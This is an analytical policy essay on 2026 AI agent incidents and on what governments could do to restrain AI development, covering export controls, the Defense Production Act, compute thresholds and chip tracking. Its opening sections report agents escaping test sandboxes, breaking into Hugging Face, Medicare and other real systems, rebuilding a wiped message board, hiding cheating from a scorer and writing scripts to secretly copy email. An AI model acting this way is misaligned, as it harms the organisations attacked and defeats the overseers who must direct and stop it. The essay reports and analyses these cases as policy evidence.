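OpenAI's supervision was worse than the damage suggests. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. One internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. Agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. California has since sued the company, alleging that it lost control of its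 agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

### Medicare and the Anthropic breaches

In June, OpenAI agents had also entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of the breach in September from an OpenAI email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that the agency might never have discovered it on its own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it not public, and that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

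OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest from April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open.

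The oldest of the three models took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and it kept going after recognising that the company was real. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems before the registry removed it. That model had considered whether the internet it was using might be real, but concluded that it was not. The newest got into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic treats the apparent improvement from oldest to newest as a hopeful sign but warns against drawing much from three uncontrolled cases. It later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of another model read a user's personal information.

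Hugging Face caught its intruders by itself, but Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July did not. A regulator who waited for victims to complain would have missed most of these intrusions.

### Poor control and catastrophe

These incidents are strong evidence that developers controlled their agents badly during testing, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Some invented probabilities show why.

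Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to control its agents well or badly. Suppose also that a breakout like July's has a 50% chance of happening in a given year if control is bad and a 5% chance if it is good. After seeing one, the official should put the probability of bad control at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

Suppose the same official puts the chance of an eventual AI catastrophe at 5%. A breakout is more likely in a world heading for catastrophe, but it could also happen in one where companies have accidents and learn from them. If the chance of a breakout is 60% in the first world and 30% in the second, a breakout would raise the official's estimate to (0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 10%. The estimate of a colleague who started at 0.1% would rise only to about 0.2%.

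The case for a modest change in the second estimate rests on several details. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards for the test and given the agents hacking tasks. Nearly all the tasks they discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents were trying to get a test score, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Hugging Face removed them and rebuilt the affected machines. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to keep their access while people tried to remove them, and then use it to do harm on a vast scale.

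There are also good arguments for a darker conclusion. OpenAI had not planned for separate agents to cooperate. Agents that tried to hide their cheating from an automatic scorer might next time try to hide it from human investigators, who would then learn less than they did in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers (IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). He is extrapolating from one incident, but he gives a timeframe, so by September 2027 it will be clear whether such swarms exist.

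### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped to write, concluded in February that the systems of the time could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working without supervision. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely that outcome was. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was arguably in that situation for a while in July, since it could not constrain agents it did not know had escaped, though it could still stop them once it found out.

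The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the July events a "significant loss of control" and warned that the next such loss might happen in financial markets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and turn out safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Because he changed his mind, his warning deserves more weight than the same warning from someone who had always held that view.

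Concern has spread well beyond safety researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibility that AI systems which do AI research will improve their successors faster and faster. Its 22 authors include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. That group is hard to dismiss as outsiders who do not understand the technology. But people can agree that a possibility deserves study and still disagree about how likely it is.

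Forecasters disagree widely about the danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other and hardly moved. Both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and an AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their timing, but it does not show that their extinction estimates were wrong.

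Other critics doubt that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued this for years. Some of these sceptics still favour regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks the models are unreliable, asked the US Senate in 2023 for strong regulation because unreliable systems can do plenty of harm.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient, and they worry that policies designed around superintelligence would concentrate power. Anthropic's breaches fit their account well, because an open connection, weak passwords and unread logs are common failings that can be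 fixed in ordinary ways. The Hugging Face attack fits it less well, because hundreds of agents combined in a way that their developer had neither planned nor noticed.

Incident counts do not settle whether the danger is clear enough either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The increase is about 8%, and the period includes more than two weeks of heavy news coverage, which probably made people more likely to report incidents.

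### Finding the cause

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It could not tell whether someone had tricked a commercial model into helping or was running an open-weight model. Neither had happened, but misuse and loss of control can look identical to a victim. Hugging Face learned what had happened because OpenAI investigated and told it.

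On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood found that most had been investigating the scorer. The difference matters to a government because better protection for the solutions would not have removed the agents' motive.

Developers also disagree about what kind of failure they face. OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic considers its own breaches closer to operational mistakes than to alignment failures, because its models had false information about where they were. Each view fits the case it describes, although Anthropic admits that the model behind the malicious package behaved in ways that would have been wrong even in a simulation. If the problem is mostly operational, a government can require better isolation and inspect it, but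 isolation would only contain the problem if training itself produces agents that cheat and persist.

OpenAI has found signs of the second. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, and the training rewarded some of this behaviour. It is less certain whether that explains the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work, a process that could take weeks or months. OpenAI had also limited the outside review to the events of 7–13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, so METR and Redwood had almost no data on the months when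 the behaviour developed.

In a smaller but more puzzling case from November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. The company suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

Officials can also suspect AI when it is not involved. In November, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on television that a contact in the industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, although Mullin himself was 98% sure the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced three of the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A few such false alarms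 could make a real one easier to ignore.

### Agreeing on a remedy

The danger from AI is least clear in the third sense, what to do about it. By 1987 negotiators knew that protecting the ozone layer meant making less of certain chemicals, and they could argue about how much less. After July 2026, people who accepted the same facts about Hugging Face recommended quite different responses.

OpenAI promised stricter isolation, more monitoring and, where necessary, slower development. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advised other organisations to have one ready. A government that banned powerful open-weight models to prevent misuse would also remove this defence. Yudkowsky and Soares would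 consider better sandboxes irrelevant and want AI development halted.

In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes that developers commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, which would leave less for building AI that improves itself. The threshold is specific, but a company could meet it by selling more services while its research continued to grow.

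The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act before the evidence is clear, but may be too late if they wait. They could partly avoid this dilemma by starting with measures that make sense on almost any view, such as requiring developers to report breaches promptly. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome such a requirement. Agreement on reporting would still not settle what would prevent a catastrophe.

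### The fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He started from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that the others do too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

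Yudkowsky expected no event to make the danger from AGI clear. Leading researchers said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with their existing tools, and by then it would be almost finished. Experts had also misjudged their own work before. Fermi thought a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely three years before he produced one.

Barnett objected in 2023 that this claim assumed a small team would build a powerful AI out of sight, whereas he expected AI to improve in plain view. Schubert had earlier made a related point about a fictional scenario in which the public forgets a serious AI accident within days, as it might forget an oil spill. He argued that an AI accident would frighten people because the technology is new and improving rapidly, whereas they understand oil spills and do not expect each one to be worse than the last.

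Events in 2026 mostly support Barnett on this. AI agents failed visibly but came nowhere near causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the result a "warning shot". Over 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, so engineers can now voice their worries without risking looking eccentric. Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that alarming behaviour had appeared only in contrived experiments is also out of date, because the July agents harmed a real victim while they were being tested.

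A narrower version of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. People who hear a fire alarm know to leave the building, but nothing in 2026 produced agreement that superintelligence was near or about what to do in response. A reasonable person could read everything about the Hugging Face attack and conclude only that OpenAI needed better sandboxes.

### What the public thinks

Thayer cites two polls from September 2026. In one, most respondents, including most Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. In the other, 63% believed that the technology could destroy humanity. The results are hard to interpret because he doesn't name the pollsters or quote the questions. Someone who thinks extinction is almost certain and someone who gives it one chance in a thousand can both say that the technology "could" destroy humanity. People may also be more willing to support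 a halt when the question does not mention what they would give up.

Wording also matters in better-documented polls. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. But respondents could have been thinking of their jobs, their children's homework or fake videos, so the poll is little evidence of how many people fear a catastrophe.

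These polls suggest that a government that restrained AI would not face a hostile public at first. They do not show that voters would still support it once they had to give something up. In many countries, the public has favoured action on climate change for decades, but this has not produced fast action.

### Rivals and cures

The reports on the July attack could make a defence ministry want AI with the same abilities. Agents that had not been instructed to attack Hugging Face found unknown flaws in its software and spread through its systems in a few days. A government that wanted such abilities, or feared that a rival would soon have them, would have a reason to hurry. OpenAI warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable, and it argued in July that defenders need advanced models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Both points are reasonable,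 and both are arguments for building more advanced models. Thayer wants more caution about self-improving AI but praises the White House's agreement with developers, partly because it lets the United States keep pace with China. American officials kept building the atomic bomb because of a mistaken belief about Germany, and a mistaken belief about China could keep them building AI.

The benefits of AI make restraint harder still. Thayer notes that cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year and believes that AI could end this. Suppose, more cautiously, that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that halting development for a year would delay this by a year. The halt would cost 60,000 American lives. Suppose also that safety work during that year would remove a twentieth of the risk that AI kills everyone. With about 340 million Americans, the result depends on which forecaster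 an official believes:

| Estimated risk of extinction | Reduction from a one-year halt (percentage points) | Expected American lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, by 2100) | 0.019 | About 65,000 |
| 3% (median AI expert, by 2100) | 0.15 | About 510,000 |
| 10% (Hubinger's minimum, within ten years) | 0.5 | About 1.7 million |

On the lowest estimate, the halt barely breaks even, and counting any other benefit of AI would make it a net loss. On the highest, it saves nearly thirty times as many lives as it loses. The calculation ignores people in other countries and future generations, and its two main assumptions are guesses, but it shows how two conscientious officials with the same information could reach opposite decisions. Officials in December 1941 and September 2008 did not face this trade-off, because letting the attack or the bank run continue had no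 benefit.

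## Which actors a state would have to direct

Officials who agreed on the danger and the remedy would still need to know whom to direct. In 1987 governments could deal with a handful of CFC makers, and in October 2008 the American Treasury could bring the heads of nine banks together in one day. A similarly small number of companies make AI hardware, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a published model.

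| Stage | Companies that matter most | Governments with the most direct reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-making machines | ASML; a few American and Japanese toolmakers | Netherlands, United States, Japan |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | Taiwan, South Korea, United States; China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | United States; China |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle, xAI; Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China | United States and host countries; China |
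| Frontier development | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China | United States, Britain (for Google DeepMind); China |
| Running open-weight models | Anyone with the hardware | None has more than local reach |

The chip supply chain has the fewest companies at the top, where ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and has never approved the sale of one of these machines to China. The United States also has some control over these exports, because the machines contain American parts and because it claims the right to license foreign goods made with American technology. But stopping the sale of new machines would slow AI only gradually, since existing machines would keep printing chips and the chips already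 in data centres would work for years.

TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's. Further down the supply chain, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Few American companies develop frontier models. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts for frontier AI with four of them, worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

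The first five stages thus involve perhaps two or three dozen companies, some of which appear at more than one stage. An order to Google, for example, would reach a company that designs chips, owns data centres and develops frontier models. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on this concentration in their plan for a worldwide pause, which would control the production and distribution of chips and access to them. These controls would apply before anyone trained a dangerous model, whereas most existing rules apply to models after training.

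A concentrated industry is also good at lobbying. In December 2025, after months of pressure from Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as military companies. No chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China.

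### Developers the United States cannot command

The US government can't order DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop training a model. It can only try to keep the hardware from them, but Chinese developers have been able to rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. A week later it put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, on its trade blacklist. Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

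China is also building its own supply chain. Huawei designs AI chips that SMIC makes with older machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. More pressure from the United States gives China more reason to finish the machine.

The Chinese government can command Chinese developers. Together, Washington and Beijing could reach nearly every company that trains frontier models, so the number of actors is not the main obstacle to a joint limit. The Baruch Plan also depended mainly on two governments, and it failed because neither wanted the agreement enough.

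Concentration becomes less useful over time, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 months, since a tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, puts the wait between 17 months and nearly four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the legal limit as methods improve, but each reduction would bring more companies under the rule, including some that regulators had not needed to watch before.

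The largest developers also benefit from better methods, so only a few companies may be able to afford the most capable model at any given time. A limit on compute could therefore slow progress at the frontier for a long time but do much less to contain any particular dangerous ability.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are numbers stored in files. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Once its developer posts the files, anyone can copy them, and every copy works as well as the original. A court can make a website take the files down, but it can't find the copies on private drives or in other countries. The developer can't switch off copies running on other people's machines, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it originally refused.

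CFCs were easier to control in this respect. Making another tonne required a factory, so closing the factories eventually ended the supply. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, and closing the company that trained it would leave every existing copy in use.

Governments would still have some influence over how people use open-weight models. A model with a terabyte of weights needs about eight H200 chips to run at full size, since each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Few people own a server that large, but many can rent one by the hour. A government could require cloud companies to check who is renting and refuse suspicious customers, which would make it harder to run a thousand agents at once. This requirement would do little about smaller models that run on a laptop.

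Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones. If the gap is four months and a closed model that can break into power companies appears in January, an open-weight model could do the same by about May. Defenders would have until then to fix their systems, provided the closed model's developer restricts access to it. That delay would be useful but short, and a rule that applied only to closed models would not lengthen it.

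But the gap might widen under a real halt. Followers learn from leaders' published methods and sometimes train on the output of leaders' models, so stopping the leaders could slow everyone else, though nobody knows by how much. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not stop the supply. A ban would work best if China also decided that publishing its strongest models was against its own interests.

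### Powers under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing in current American law to the powers officials used over industry in the Second World War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the 1950 act's three remaining parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers other powers, such as voluntary agreements with industry.

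President Biden used the act's information-gathering power, also in Title VII, in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report on the training, their safety tests and who held the weights. Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials can use a reporting rule like this to learn what companies are doing, but not to stop it.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I is much stronger. The government routinely uses its priority power. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for access to an AI model, the developer would have to serve it before commercial customers. The act also lets the president force a company to accept a contract, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used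 the allocation power in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, but it has barely been used since and hardly tested in court.

In principle, a president might use allocation to restrain AI by reserving data-centre capacity for defence and medical work, leaving less for training. A developer would reply that Congress wrote the law to get things made. A court would then have to decide whether limiting AI counts as promoting national defence, and a judge might well find that argument more convincing after a catastrophe than before one.

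Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act by five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president could meet that condition by declaring a national emergency himself.

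### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act and then used two other powers against it. The dispute began over a military contract in which Anthropic barred using its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all his department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree.

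Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might have made. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on different terms, though Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. Retraining Claude to remove its built-in safeguards would look much more like making a new product, which the act does not clearly let a president demand. Courts also tend to expect Congress to have clearly authorized any sweeping power the executive claims. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, according to WTOP News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

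The government never tested these arguments. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Critics pointed out that the same officials had just called the technology so important that they might need to seize control of it.

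Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and the order to contractors, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 20 November.

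The case shows that losing government business is a fairly weak threat to a company with many private customers. Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of its $14 billion in annual revenue that February. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban. By contrast, the government bought nearly everything that wartime contractors made. The order to other military contractors could have done more damage, but the California court blocked that part.

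The Pentagon was using its power to loosen limits on AI. Former officials warned that companies could hardly promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". A government with strong tools for directing AI companies can use them to weaken safeguards, the opposite of what safety advocates hope for.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day. After about two weeks the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first major use of export-control law directly against AI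 models rather than chips or other hardware.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that it also promised to give officials access to models before release. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

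This is the strongest recent evidence that a government can restrain a frontier developer quickly. The order needed no new law, and Anthropic complied within a day. But it limited only who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next one. It worked because customers reached the models through systems Anthropic could shut off, and it would have come too late if the company had already published the weights.

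### Pauses and appeals from the industry

The developers began asking for restraint after the attack on Hugging Face, starting with their employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. It proposed outside evaluators inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others and that Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also gave their support, according to Joel Thayer in Townhall. Most of these companies later signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

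On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Like a CFC maker in 1986, it had reason to want a rule that would bind its domestic competitors, though such a rule would not apply to developers in China.

Some companies also stopped work temporarily. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its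 authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions cost the companies money and delayed their work, so dismissing them as publicity would be unfair. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when it would be safe to resume. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, the model it had released in September.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call for a slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. He argued that companies would be safer if they used most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself, and Thayer says Meta has pledged to do so. The pledge suits Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising on its apps. Like Thayer's proposed 75% minimum, it could also let research grow along with sales. Suppose a developer raises the share of its computing power that serves customers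 from 40% to 75%. The share left for research falls from 60% to 25%, but once the developer has 2.4 times as much computing power, it can do as much research as before.

Companies that want to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law, because they would be competitors agreeing to limit their output. They have asked for an exemption, which Thayer calls "dubious". The Defense Production Act may already offer a partial answer. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies if he finds a direct threat to national defence or preparedness, and it gives the companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions under the agreement. This power does not expire with the rest of the act. To use it this way, the president would have to want the companies to slow down.

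### Nothing safer to sell

The appeals of 2026 look a little like DuPont's change of position on CFCs. In both cases, companies that once resisted binding rules came to support some after evidence of harm had grown and regulation had become more likely. However, DuPont could expect to sell its customers a different refrigerant, and CFCs were only a small part of its business.

The closest thing an AI developer has to a substitute product is the model it already sells. If all companies stopped training at once, customers would still pay for today's models, and no company would lose customers to a newer model. A joint halt would therefore hurt current revenue much less than a halt by one company alone, which helps explain why developers keep asking for coordination.

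A long halt to training could lower AI companies' share prices even if no customer left. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. In May its revenue had been running at $47 billion a year. Even if that had doubled by November, investors were paying about 20 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expect the company to keep growing very fast. A long halt would undermine that expectation. DuPont's shareholders had no comparable stake in CFCs.

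Developers that make models safer could eventually have something like DuPont's new refrigerant to sell. Customers would probably pay more for agents that reliably stay within their limits, and a company that could build them would gain from a rule requiring every rival to do the same. OpenAI had not managed to make GPT-6.1 Astra that reliable by the end of September 2026. DuPont, by contrast, mainly needed a rule that would make customers pay for its replacements.

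## Whether compliance with limits on AI can be measured

A government that wants to limit AI has to decide what to measure. It could limit the compute used to train a model, the number of chips a company holds, or the abilities of the finished model, or it could require developers to follow certain safety practices. People worry mostly about abilities, but these are hard to measure. Most proposals therefore start with compute. It is a cruder guide to danger, but it is easier to quantify, and using a lot of it requires chips, buildings and electricity that outsiders may be able to see.

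Safety practices are hard to check unless the rule is very specific. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies complains that nobody could ever show a promise worded that way to be false. A rule could instead require a company to keep its agents' logs for a year. An auditor could easily confirm that, but the company could comply without reading any of the logs.

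### Counting operations

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

Training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training actually achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, and utilization is 40%:

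10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. At 35% utilization, the same run would use about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. An inspector who has counted the chips and the days still needs to know the utilization, which usually means asking the developer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

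The EU's threshold triggers duties, but several proposed treaties would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare them in *How to Catch a GPU*. A draft from MIRI researchers sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and two other proposals set it at 10²⁷. The ceiling determines how small a secret site inspectors would have to find. The times below come from the formula, assuming H100s at 40% utilization, and the last column summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's findings.

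| Chips at the site | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Can satellites identify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years | No, it fits in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |

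A violator would need a site of roughly 100,000 chips to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, but could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with a thousand chips.

### Finding the chips

Hatz, reviewing the nuclear analogy, found that many writers treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. A chip registry would work like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep. It would give each chip an identity when it leaves the factory and record every later owner until the chip is destroyed. The registry would reveal when a chip went missing between two declared owners, but it would miss chips that were never registered. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new research, and the small number of chip factories would help.

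Epoch AI has assembled a partial substitute from public sources. It traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips untraced. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but if they were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch matched only 15% of the chips to a particular facility, though it looked only for large sites.

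A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and gets back a correctly signed reply within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, but the check would fail if somebody copied the chip's secret key into a device in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

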